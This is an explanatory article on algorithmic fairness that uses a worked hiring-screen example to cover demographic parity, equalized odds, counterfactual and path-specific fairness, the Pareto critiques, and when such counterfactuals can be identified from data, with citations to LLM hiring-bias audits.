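# Making a model's decisions ignore forbidden factors by training its internal computation

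## What it means for a decision to depend on a forbidden factor

A forbidden factor is a fact about a person or situation that should not affect a decision. For example, a lender may consider an applicant's income but not their race. Similarly, a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own, should give the same answer to a medical question whether or not the person asking has hinted at the answer they hope for. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who developed most of the theory, usually call such a factor a "protected" or "sensitive" attribute. Law and ethics determine which factors are forbidden. The technical problems are to tell whether a model's decisions depend on a forbidden factor and to build a model whose decisions do not.

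In one family of proposals, engineers train or edit a model's intermediate computation so that the forbidden factor makes no difference there, in the hope that it will then make no difference to the decision. Whether that hope is sound is partly a question of what "depend" means. People use the word in at least three senses, and in practice a decision can depend on a factor in one sense but not in another.

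### Parity in the outputs

The simplest tests look at decisions and nothing else. Write A for the forbidden factor, with values 0 and 1 for two groups, and Ŷ for the decision, with 1 for acceptance. Demographic parity requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists several names for this condition, of which "equal acceptance rate" is the most descriptive. For models that produce a score instead of a yes or no, *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2023) gives a strong and a weak version. The strong version requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group, so that any cut-off accepts the same share of each group. The weak version, called parity in expectation, requires only that the average scores be equal.

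Other conditions compare error rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which requires the prediction to be independent of A among people with the same true outcome. For loans, this means that people who would repay must have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, and people who would default must also have the same chance in both groups. Equal opportunity applies this requirement only to people who would repay. Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. A bank can satisfy it by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor when true repayment rates differ between groups, whereas equalized odds always allows one.

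All of these are forms of output parity, and Hardt and colleagues proved that all of them, including their own proposal, share a limit. They constructed two scenarios. In the first, the most accurate score adds together a relevant feature, such as a driving record, and a feature that merely encodes the group, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the second, the most accurate score is a single feature, such as income, that differs between groups and alone determines the chance of repayment. The joint statistics of score, true outcome and group are identical in the two scenarios, so any test that uses only those statistics must give the same result for both, even though the first score profiles people by group and the second arguably does not.

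### Three senses of dependence

The weakest sense of dependence is statistical association, where a decision depends on A if its distribution differs between the groups defined by A. The demographic form of output parity is the absence of this association. A difference between the groups is a fact about the population and doesn't establish what caused it.

A tester can check for dependence more directly by changing the field that records A, keeping every other input the same, and running the model again. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, built an automated tool on this idea. They call a program causally fair if no such change alters its output, and they measure discrimination as the share of inputs for which one does. Their running example, an imaginary loan program, shows that this kind of dependence and association can each occur without the other. Suppose the program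 accepts a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The acceptance rates are equal, but the program applies a different rule to each race. If the program instead reads only income and savings, changing an applicant's recorded age never changes its output, but it accepts older applicants at a higher rate than younger ones in a population where older people have more of both.

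Real systems show the same gap between rates and flips. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models pairs of job applications identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the callback rates differed by 0.14 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the decision changed with the name in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs, 871 times in favour of the White-coded name and 904 times in favour of the Black-coded one. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the audit with a significant gap in favour of White-coded names (2.12 points), changed its decision in fewer pairs, 1,396. These changes show that the name mattered but not necessarily that race did, because the race audit has no pairs with two names from the same racial list, and any change of name might tip a borderline application.

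Flipping a field also leaves out the factor's effects on the rest of a person's life. Race or gender affects where people grow up, what schools they attend and which jobs employers offer them. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out, for loan decisions, that prejudice makes gender influence job opportunities. The same applicant with another gender would therefore probably have submitted a different application. In the third sense of dependence, a decision depends on a factor if it would have been different had the factor, and everything that follows from it, been different in the world. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) named the corresponding fairness condition in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is counterfactually fair if it is the same in the actual world and in the world where that individual belonged to the other group.

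The flip can be a different kind of comparison from this, rather than an approximation to it, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*. If A affects an attribute X, no individual would keep the same X as A varied. Holding X fixed therefore compares two different people who happen to have the same X.

### Structural causal models and the counterfactual recipe

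To say what would have happened if something had been different, we need a model of what causes what. A structural causal model has three parts: the observed variables, a set of unobserved background variables (the noise), and one equation for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and its noise. We can draw the equations as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The usual theory assumes that no chain of arrows leads back to its start.

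An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations as they are. Researchers write do(A = 1) for an intervention that sets A to 1. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) explains that the resulting distribution describes a population in which A has been forced to be 1, whatever its original value. Selecting the people who already have A = 1 can give a different answer, for instance when A and the outcome have a common cause.

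A counterfactual concerns one individual about whom there is already evidence, and computing it takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise. From what is known about the person, work out the values, or the probable values, of their background variables.
2. Change the cause. Replace the equation for A with the alternative value.
3. Recompute. Run the remaining equations forward with the person's own noise.

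Keeping the noise makes the result a statement about the same person, which can matter a great deal. In an example from Loftus and colleagues, each person has a hidden fair coin, and the decision equals A if the coin shows 1 and the opposite of A if it shows 0. Half the population is accepted whether everyone is put in group 1 or group 0, so A has no effect at the group level. Yet every person would get the opposite decision if their group changed. Finding this individual-level effect requires someone to supply the equations, which data can only partly confirm.

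### A screening example

A small made-up case will make these distinctions concrete. An employer scores job applicants with a model. Group membership A is a fair coin, 0 or 1, and is the forbidden factor. Each applicant has a test score Q = 0.8A + U, where U is independent noise with mean zero, so group 1 averages 0.8 higher. Each lives in neighbourhood 0 or 1, and the neighbourhood N equals A with probability 0.9. The model's score is

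S = Q − N.

In group 1 the average test score is 0.8 and the average of N is 0.9, which gives an average S of −0.1. In group 0 the averages are 0 and 0.1, which also gives −0.1. Group 1's higher test scores raise its average S by 0.8 relative to group 0, and its neighbourhoods lower it by the same amount. An auditor who compares only mean scores would miss that the model deducts a full point from anyone who lives in neighbourhood 1, where nine in ten residents belong to group 1. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which a model favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, and the two biases offset each other in the totals.

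The cancellation makes the two groups' average scores equal, but their distributions still differ. In group 0, 90% of people score U and 10% score U − 1. In group 1, 90% score U − 0.2 and 10% score U + 0.8. If U is normal with standard deviation 0.1 and the employer accepts scores above −0.1, it accepts about 76% of group 0 and 24% of group 1. With a standard deviation of 1 and a cut-off at zero, the rates are roughly 47% and 46%, and an auditor with a modest sample would miss the difference.

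The counterfactual recipe needs an equation for N. We can use one in which N equals A, except for a random tenth of applicants, for whom it takes the other value. Other equations fit the same frequencies but give different answers for individuals. Take two applicants from group 0, both with a test score of 0.5, one living in neighbourhood 0 and the other in neighbourhood 1. The first step gives U = 0.5 for both and identifies the second applicant as one of the exceptions. Setting A to 1 and recomputing gives the following.

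| Applicant | A | Q | N | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, as things are | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First, had A been 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Second, as things are | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second, had A been 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

Nine in ten applicants from group 0 would lose 0.2 from the change and one in ten would gain 1.8, so the average change is again zero even though everyone's score depends on their group. The recipe gives only the total change for each person. It doesn't separate the part that comes through the test from the part that comes through the neighbourhood, which matters if the employer may legitimately use the test.

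*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where two groups' predictions have the same full distribution, not just the same mean. Two independent random quantities fill two input features, group membership determines which quantity goes into which feature, and the model adds the features. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, but the distribution of each feature's contribution to the prediction, measured with Shapley values (a standard way of dividing a prediction among its inputs), differs. The paper concludes that the groups receive equal outcomes without equal treatment. But if the definitions of the two features are read as causal equations, changing a person's group swaps the two quantities and leaves the sum unchanged, so nobody's prediction would change. On this reading, the forbidden factor affects the features and their contributions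 but not the result. A difference inside a model therefore does not prove that a decision depends on the forbidden factor, just as equal averages do not prove that it is independent.

### Why leaving the factor out is not enough

The screening model never receives A, so it passes the flip test trivially because there is no field to flip. It also satisfies what Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, the rule that an algorithm is fair as long as it doesn't explicitly use the forbidden factor. But it still penalises group 1 through the neighbourhood, N, which is a typical proxy for A. Hardt and colleagues call such inputs redundant encodings. Galhotra and colleagues cite the software that chose where Amazon would offer free same-day delivery in 2016. It did not explicitly consider race, but it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood had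 the service.

Withholding the factor can even make matters worse. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving but can observe whether a car is red. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges them. If the insurer also knows race, it can subtract the part of the preference that race explains, and in a linear model the remainder measures only aggression. The same correction works in the screening example. A model with access to A could compute Q − 0.8A, which equals U and does not change when A changes, while a model without A can only estimate U.

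Deleting a forbidden factor can still work well when it reaches the model mainly through one removable field. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five language models on Japanese CVs and found that all five preferred female candidates. It reports that instructing the models to be gender-neutral made no meaningful difference, while removing the name eliminated nearly the whole effect. However, these CVs signalled gender through names chosen for that purpose, whereas an ordinary applicant's history may signal it in many places.

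### Layers, activations and an internal guarantee

If the factor can come back in through other inputs, the next place to look for it is inside the model. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and the last layer converts them into a decision. A large language model has thousands of activations for each word or word fragment at every layer. The screening model has only two intermediate quantities, Q and N, with weights 1 and −1.

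A model's activations, unlike a person's reasoning, can be inspected and changed. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding company descriptions and selective hiring criteria to the prompt produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race and gender. It reduced those differences by finding the directions in the activations that correlate with race and gender and neutralising them while the model ran. Other methods build a similar constraint into training.

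Suppose such a method gave the activations at some layer exactly the same distribution in both groups. Any decision computed from that layer alone would then have the same distribution in both groups at every cut-off, which is more than the screening model achieves. But so does the decision in the hidden-coin example, even though it reverses for every person whose group changes. If training instead made the activations identical for two copies of an application that differ only in the name, the decision would be the same for both copies. This would not show whether the decision would stay the same for an applicant whose school, street and work history would also have been different had their group been different. What would an internal guarantee add to a test of the outputs, and what exactly would it guarantee?

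## Separating permitted from forbidden paths of influence

Someone has to specify exactly which influences a model should exclude before engineers can guarantee that it excludes them. Counterfactual fairness excludes every influence of the forbidden factor, including indirect influence through anything the factor has shaped, such as schooling or work history. Many people would allow some of these influences and forbid others, so researchers have developed definitions that treat each path from factor to decision separately.

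### Counterfactual fairness in symbols

Write X for everything else observed about a person, and Ŷ(A←a) for the decision that person would receive if A were set to a and all the consequences followed. For a person with X = x and A = a, Kusner and colleagues require

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other value a′ that A can take. The facts after the bar are the same on both sides because both sides concern the same person, whose noise we infer from the actual x and a. Only the value of A differs. The probabilities allow for whatever remains uncertain about the noise.

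One way to satisfy the condition is to use only variables that A doesn't affect, directly or indirectly. But race and sex affect almost everything an institution records, which often leaves only the noise, and that has to be estimated. Kusner and colleagues estimated it from survey data on 21,790 American law students to predict their first-year grades. For one of their fair models, they predicted each student's entrance exam score and earlier grades from race and sex, then kept only the residuals, meaning how far the student was above or below those predictions. This model was modestly less accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used race, sex, exam score and earlier grades, and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. Its fairness depends on the assumed equations, which the experiment did not test.

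### Splitting an influence by path

American courts have often framed discrimination more narrowly. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, cite a federal appeals court's 1996 test, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the ...". Applying this test to a woman means imagining her sex changed but her CV the same, even though her sex may have helped shape the CV.

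To express this, we need A to take one value for one purpose and another value for another. Let M be a mediator, a variable through which A affects the outcome Y. The nested counterfactual

Y(a, M(a′))

is the outcome if A were a while M took the value it would have had under a′. If a means "man", a′ means "woman" and M is the CV, this is the decision a woman would get if the employer treated her as a man but read the CV she has as a woman. Nabi and Shpitser offer a medical analogy. A nicotine patch gives a person the nicotine exposure of a smoker and the smoke exposure of a non-smoker.

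The nested counterfactual splits the total effect of A in two:

- Direct effect: E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]
- Indirect effect, through M: E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))]

The middle term cancels when we add them, leaving the total effect, E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a′)].

The same device works path by path when there are more variables. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagine a college where race affects educational opportunity, opportunity affects both academic preparation and the admission test score, and preparation also affects the score. The college might accept the influence that runs through preparation but reject the influence that runs straight from opportunity to the score, which may reflect access to test coaching. To remove only the second influence, we compute preparation from the applicant's actual opportunity, then compute the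 test score from that preparation and the opportunity the applicant would have had as a member of the other group. This calculation uses two different values of opportunity for the same applicant, which no real applicant could have, so no experiment on real applicants could reproduce it directly.

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that most causal definitions of fairness differ only in which paths carry the change in A and which facts about the person we take as given. Counterfactual fairness uses all the paths and takes all the observed facts as given. The average effect on a population also uses all the paths but takes no facts as given. Direct discrimination uses only the arrow from A to the decision. Whether data can determine any of these quantities is a separate problem.

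Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, proposed labelling variables instead of paths. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows runs from A to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. The absence of unresolved discrimination is a causal counterpart of demographic parity when there are no resolving variables, and of equalized odds when the true outcome is the only one. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that the joint statistics of group, features and outcome are not in general enough to determine whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. The proof reuses the two scenarios of Hardt and colleagues, which have different causal graphs.

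Labeling variables is easier than judging every path, which Kilbertus and colleagues call tedious in practice. It is also coarser, because each label applies to a whole variable. The college's test score reflects both preparation and coaching, but it would have to be labeled as either resolving or not.

### The screening example, path by path

In the screening example, A affects the score S = Q − N by two paths, through the test score Q and through the neighbourhood N. With A set to 0 on both paths, the average S is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Changing A to 1 only on the path through N gives 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so the effect through N is −0.8. Changing it only on the path through Q gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the effect through Q is +0.8. Changing it on both paths gives 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 again, so the total effect is 0.

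The same calculation works for the two group 0 applicants from the earlier table, who both scored 0.5 on the test.

| Applicant | Actual score | A changed through N only | A changed through Q only | A changed through both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (neighbourhood 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Second (neighbourhood 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The path through the test would add 0.8 points to each applicant's score. The path through the neighbourhood would subtract a point from the first applicant's score and add a point to the second's. These effects add up because the score is a simple sum. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that effects do not always add up. For example, if an employer rejected anyone who failed either of two checks, removing one obstacle might change nothing unless the other was also removed.

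Suppose the employer may use the test, so that the path through Q is permitted and the path through N is forbidden. The simplest remedy is to drop the neighbourhood and score people on Q. The groups' average scores then differ by 0.8. If U is normal with standard deviation 1 and the cut-off is zero, the employer accepts 50% of group 0 and 79% of group 1, whereas the original model accepted 47% and 46%. Removing the forbidden influence has widened the gap in acceptance rates to 29 percentage points, so an auditor who compared only those rates would prefer the original model.

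Dropping a variable also discards any legitimate information it holds, so *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) corrects the affected variables instead. The method estimates the person's noise, removes the forbidden contribution of A, and recomputes everything downstream. This works smoothly for a variable like Q, where the correction is a subtraction, but gives an odd result for the neighbourhood. In the equation we have been using, one applicant in ten is an exception who lives in the neighbourhood typical of the other group. If we correct everyone to the neighbourhood they would have had with A = 0, a group 1 applicant in neighbourhood 0 moves to neighbourhood 1 and loses a point, while group 1 applicants in neighbourhood 1 lose nothing. The corrected score respects the path restriction only if that equation is true.

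If every path is forbidden, the fair score is the corrected score from earlier, U = Q − 0.8A, which the model can compute only if it has A at decision time. An employer who is not allowed to record A could subtract 0.8N instead, which gives the right score for nine applicants in ten. For the remaining tenth, the correction has the wrong sign, and their scores would change by 1.6 if their group changed.

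So a model may have to use a factor in order to ignore its influence, which can look like what the rule was meant to prevent. Of two applicants with a test score of 0.5, the one from group 0 gets 0.5 and the one from group 1 gets −0.3. Changing only the recorded value of A therefore changes the output by 0.8, so the model fails the flip test even though it is counterfactually fair. Silva (2024) defends this kind of result in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* with the case of a student whose disability limits study time. If that student earns the same grades as a student without the disability, they would probably have done better without it, and a counterfactually fair score can recognise this. Such a model may still be illegal, since Loftus and colleagues note that the law sometimes forbids treating otherwise similar people differently by group.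 The network's activations must also carry A until the subtraction is done, so removing every trace of A from them would make the subtraction impossible.

Supplying A is not enough, though. If job performance depends only on U, a linear model that predicts performance from Q and A will learn Q − 0.8A. But if the training data contain ratings from supervisors who mark group 1 down by half a point, the best prediction of those ratings is Q − 1.3A, which equals U − 0.5A and reproduces the supervisors' prejudice exactly. Kusner and colleagues make the same point using the example of a university that predicts graduates' success in a world where gender affects that success.

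### Choosing the forbidden paths

The equations don't determine whether the employer should use Q or U. The court's formulation forbids only the direct path. Nilforoshan and colleagues observe that a college with an affirmative action policy might do the reverse, considering race directly while guarding against its influence through culturally biased tests. Which paths are permitted can also depend on the job. Nabi and Shpitser suggest that gender may fairly influence a hiring decision through a physical fitness test in construction but not in accounting.

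Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 are the standard example of a path whose fairness is disputed. The university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women, according to Loftus and colleagues. Individual departments admitted men and women at roughly the same rates, but women applied more often to the most selective ones. The disputed path runs from gender through choice of department to rejection. Chiappa and Gillam say that this effect is not unfair. Kusner and colleagues found it acceptable in 2017, if applicants controlled their choice of department. A year later, the same four researchers, publishing as Loftus and colleagues, stressed that applicants do not choose free of outside influence. They quoted the original study's conclusion that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields, and argued that one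 can still judge the outcome unfair for that reason. The disagreement is about how much responsibility people bear for choices that their society has shaped, not about the admission figures or the causal graph.

Nobody will examine every path, so the default for unexamined paths also matters. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish a sceptical viewpoint, which treats every path from A as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, from a benevolent one, which accepts every path except those that pass through a designated proxy. In the screening example, a sceptic would forbid the use of Q until the employer had justified the test. Under the benevolent viewpoint, the employer could use Q immediately and would only have to deal with N.

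People may also want to permit only part of a path. Suppose that, of the 0.8 advantage on the test, 0.5 comes from skills the job needs and 0.3 from coaching. An employer who accepts the advantage from skills but not from coaching should use Q − 0.3A, which leaves a group gap of 0.5. This again requires A, as well as knowing how the 0.8 divides between skills and coaching.

### Rules that everyone would want to change

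Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that causal fairness rules usually lead to bad policies, even when the moral question is settled and the equations are known. In their college example, the decision-makers all want more graduates and more students from an under-represented group, but they differ in how much weight they give the second goal. The argument applies to any set of people who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group, but who may disagree on trade-offs between groups. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of these people would prefer the same alternative policy, and that alternative admits no more students than the college has room for.

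For people with such preferences, an efficient policy sets a cut-off for each group and admits everyone above it. A causal fairness rule usually prevents this, because it ties each applicant's chance of admission to the chances of the people that applicant might have been. By the theorem, for almost every distribution of applicants and their counterfactual versions, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. The theorem requires that each group be able to contain applicants worth admitting. The applicants' values to the decision-makers must also vary smoothly, jointly across their actual and counterfactual versions, without many applicants sharing exactly the same value. Finally, the rule must compare applicants within a finite number of categories, at least two of which include members of every group. "Almost every" means the exceptions are negligible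 in a precise mathematical sense, though a particular case can still be one of them.

In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery that ignored academic preparation. A second theorem explains why. Fairness requires the highest chance of admission that any applicant has to equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone who contributes to it is at the maximum. If the applicant might have had any test score in the other group, then everyone in that group must have this same top chance, and repeating the argument for the remaining applicants gives everyone the same chance. The college can still select on features that race does not affect, so if age were one, it could select on age but not on test scores.

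Neither theorem applies to the screening example. Membership of group 1 adds exactly 0.8 to every applicant's test score, so each person has only one possible counterfactual score. An employer can be counterfactually fair by setting group 1's cut-off 0.8 higher than group 0's, and can still choose the applicants with the best scores within each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention such exceptions but expect them to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways.

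How much the first theorem counts against causal fairness depends on whose preferences matter. The theorem considers only people whose sole concern is who gets in. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to influence a decision might knowingly accept fewer graduates to prevent it. Graduation rates may also reflect discrimination that students face after admission. Silva also distinguishes predictions from decisions. A college could make counterfactually fair predictions and then pursue diversity as an explicit goal when it decides whom to admit. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) also questions the goals that decision-makers optimise, but it includes an example in which every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness seems intuitively unfair.

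The lottery result is harder to answer because it follows from the fairness rule regardless of anyone's preferences. If the recorded features reveal too little about how an applicant would have turned out in the other group, an exactly fair decision cannot use them. A designer can assume a tighter link between the actual and counterfactual versions of each person, as the screening example does, or require fairness only on average within broad categories of applicants. The second option avoids the lottery theorem, but according to Nilforoshan and colleagues the resulting policies are typically still Pareto dominated.

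### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

If the fair score U has the same distribution in both groups, the causal theory may seem unnecessary. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are essentially the same. They show that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background variables are independent of A. They also claim that a trivial modification makes any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. The modification is to treat the prediction itself as the estimate of the background variable. Demographic parity makes this estimate independent of A, and a decision that copies it will not change when A changes. In their experiments, two simple methods for achieving parity did better than three existing counterfactual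 methods on fairness, accuracy and efficiency.

Silva replies that labeling a number calculated from the data a background variable does not make it a cause of the data. Suppose that scores in each group follow a standard normal distribution, and that each person has two potential scores, one for each group they might belong to, with correlation ρ. A decision based on the score satisfies demographic parity for any ρ, but it is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. For example, if ρ is 0.5, a person in group 0 who scores 2 would have scored 1 on average in group 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. Nobody observes the same person in both groups, so no experiment can measure ρ. For any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, the averaging argument of Nilforoshan and colleagues also applies, and the only counterfactually fair rule based on group and score is a lottery.

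The screening example depends on the same assumption. We wrote Q = 0.8A + U, where each person has a single U that stays the same whichever group they belong to. If each person had two noise terms, one for each group, every observable frequency could be unchanged. Q − 0.8A would still satisfy demographic parity, but it would no longer be counterfactually fair. Silva accepts that parity can ensure counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions such as a single U, but objects to leaving those assumptions out of the claim.

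The opposite inference, from counterfactual fairness to parity, needs its own assumption, that A shares no causes with the variables used in the decision. Nabi and Shpitser invent a population in which 99% of men and 1% of women have a criminal conviction. An employer who hired on gender alone would be counterfactually fair with respect to convictions, because a conviction doesn't change anyone's gender. But that employer would hire people with and without convictions at very different rates. In Nabi and Shpitser's own example, the employer hires about 6% of those with convictions and 5% of those without. If convictions were assigned at random, the rates would be 3.5% and 12.5%. Once some paths are permitted, the link with parity disappears, as the gap of 0.8 in the score Q shows.

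Rosenblatt and Witter's modification therefore proves only that a given predictor is fair under some causal model, whereas an applicant's claim concerns the causes that actually operate. Their experiments are also limited evidence because, as Silva points out, one of the three supposedly counterfactual methods only left out the protected attributes, a practice the original paper rejects. They do identify a practical overlap between the two fairness conditions when every path is forbidden, the background variables are independent of A, and group membership shifts everyone's features by the same amount. Subtracting group averages then satisfies both conditions, and the causal model justifies this calculation without changing it.

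### Invariance along some paths only

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the case for specifying causes beyond fairness. They argue that fairness, privacy and robustness all require a model's behaviour to stay stable under some kind of change. In their view, these requirements often conflict with each other and with accuracy because engineers enforce them on every statistical dependence at once. They propose selective invariance, which blocks only the unacceptable paths of influence.

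One example uses simulated patients, for whom a model must predict readmission to hospital within 30 days. Age, the protected attribute, may influence the prediction through laboratory results but not directly or through insurance type. A conventional method left out age and penalised predictions for depending on it. This weakened the permitted path through laboratory results as well as the forbidden path through insurance, and accuracy fell substantially. A model that used the causal graph to choose its inputs did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with only partial causal knowledge came second overall but outperformed that model at a hospital absent from the training data.

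The simulation is a weak test of the general claim, because Binkyte and colleagues built it as an illustration and measured fairness as low sensitivity to insurance type, an input the graph-based model had already discarded. They acknowledge that a mistaken graph can produce the wrong invariances, and that people may still consider it unfair to rely on a real causal relationship. They also regard a complete causal graph as impractical for large language models. There they expect engineers to rely mainly on varied training data and on constraints on how outputs respond to altered inputs. One of their examples replaces "he" with "she" in a request for a recommendation letter and requires an equivalent letter. This changes only the direct path, since the career described in the request stays the same.

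## When counterfactuals can be determined from data

The causal definitions of fairness depend on quantities nobody observes, such as the test score an applicant would have had in the other group. A causal quantity is identifiable if we can compute it from the available data under stated assumptions. If it is not identifiable, two causal models can fit all the data equally well but imply different answers about whether a decision is fair, and more data of the same kind will not determine which answer is right.

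### Observing, intervening and asking about one person

Causal questions come in three levels, often called a ladder after the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work. The neighbourhoods in the screening example show how the levels differ.

- **Observing:** How many members of group 1 live in neighbourhood 1? Ordinary records are enough to answer this.
- **Intervening:** How many people would live in neighbourhood 1 if someone assigned everybody to group 1? This takes a randomised experiment, or assumptions that let records stand in for one.
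- **Counterfactual:** This applicant belongs to group 0 and lives in neighbourhood 0. Where would she have lived had she belonged to group 1?

An experiment assigns different values of A to different people and compares their average outcomes. We never see the same person with both values at the same moment, so even a perfect experiment can fail to determine the counterfactual.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

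Let A and U be independent fair coins, where A is the forbidden factor and U is noise. Here are two models of a feature X:

- **Independent model:** X = U.
- **Flipping model:** X = A xor U, which is 1 when A and U differ and 0 when they match.

In both models, each of the four combinations of A and X occurs a quarter of the time. If an experimenter sets A to 0 or to 1, X still takes each of its two values half the time in both models. But if we keep a person's U and change their A, X never changes in the independent model and always changes in the flipping model. We therefore can't determine which model is right from the data, even if we include data from any randomised experiment on A.

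Suppose an employer accepts exactly the applicants with X = 1. This rule is counterfactually fair in the independent model, but in the flipping model every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their group been different. The earlier hidden-coin example is a version of the flipping model, and the independent model is a harmless alternative that fits the same statistics.

Experiments reveal more when A has an effect on average. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) constructs two models in which X is 1 for two thirds of people when A is 0 and for one third when A is 1. Changing A changes X for everyone in one model and for only a third of people in the other. These are the largest and smallest shares possible, since X must change for at least a third of people to produce the average drop. An experiment can therefore establish a minimum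 share of people affected, but that minimum is zero when the average effect is zero.

The same gap affects the screening example. We assumed that a tenth of applicants always live in the neighbourhood typical of the other group. Suppose instead that a tenth would live in neighbourhood 1 and another tenth in neighbourhood 0 whatever their group, and that everyone else lives in the neighbourhood that matches their group. N still equals A with probability 0.9 in each group. But the group 0 applicant in neighbourhood 1 who scored −0.5 would have scored 1.3 in group 1 under the old equation, whereas under the new one she would have stayed in neighbourhood 1 and scored 0.3.

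### The recanting witness

Averages over a population are often easier to determine than individual counterfactuals. In the screening example, the average effects of −0.8 through the neighbourhood and +0.8 through the test follow from the group averages alone, provided that nothing hidden affects both group membership and the features. Some path-specific effects cannot be determined even as averages, and Avin and colleagues found the condition that distinguishes these from the ones that can.

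In the college example, race (Z) affects educational opportunity (R), which affects the test score (Y) both directly and through academic preparation (V). Isolating the effect of Z that travels through V requires V to respond to the value R would have if Z changed, while Y responds directly to the value R has when Z stays the same. Avin and colleagues call a variable like R a recanting witness because it must take different values on different paths, like a witness who changes their story.

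In general, R is a recanting witness if the cause reaches R by a path we want to count, and R reaches the outcome both by a path we want to count and by one we want to exclude. To compute the effect, we would need to know how often each pair of values of R, with and without the change in Z, occurs in the same person. The coin models show that we cannot learn this. Avin and colleagues proved it by extending their own pair of models so that V copies R, and Y is 1 if V, R or a fair coin is 1. When R takes its changed value on one path and its original value on the other, Y is always 1 in one model but is 0 for a sixth of people in the other.

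Their medical example includes two similar questions, only one of which can be answered from data. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. The first question is how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as often as they would have without AZT. We cannot determine this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so it would have to take its value with AZT on one path and its value without AZT on the other. We can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

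*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states that, without hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness for it. The "if" direction assumes that certain variables are independent across different counterfactual worlds, an assumption that *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) spells out for a related effect. No experiment can check this independence, because no one can be observed in two worlds. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids comparisons across worlds by defining effects in a way that future randomised trials could test.

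Avin and colleagues note that a recanting witness does not prevent identification of path-specific effects if the equations are linear, because the effect along a path is then the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Without some such restriction the problem remains, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes path-specific effects with a recanting witness as generally non-identifiable.

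### Hidden common causes

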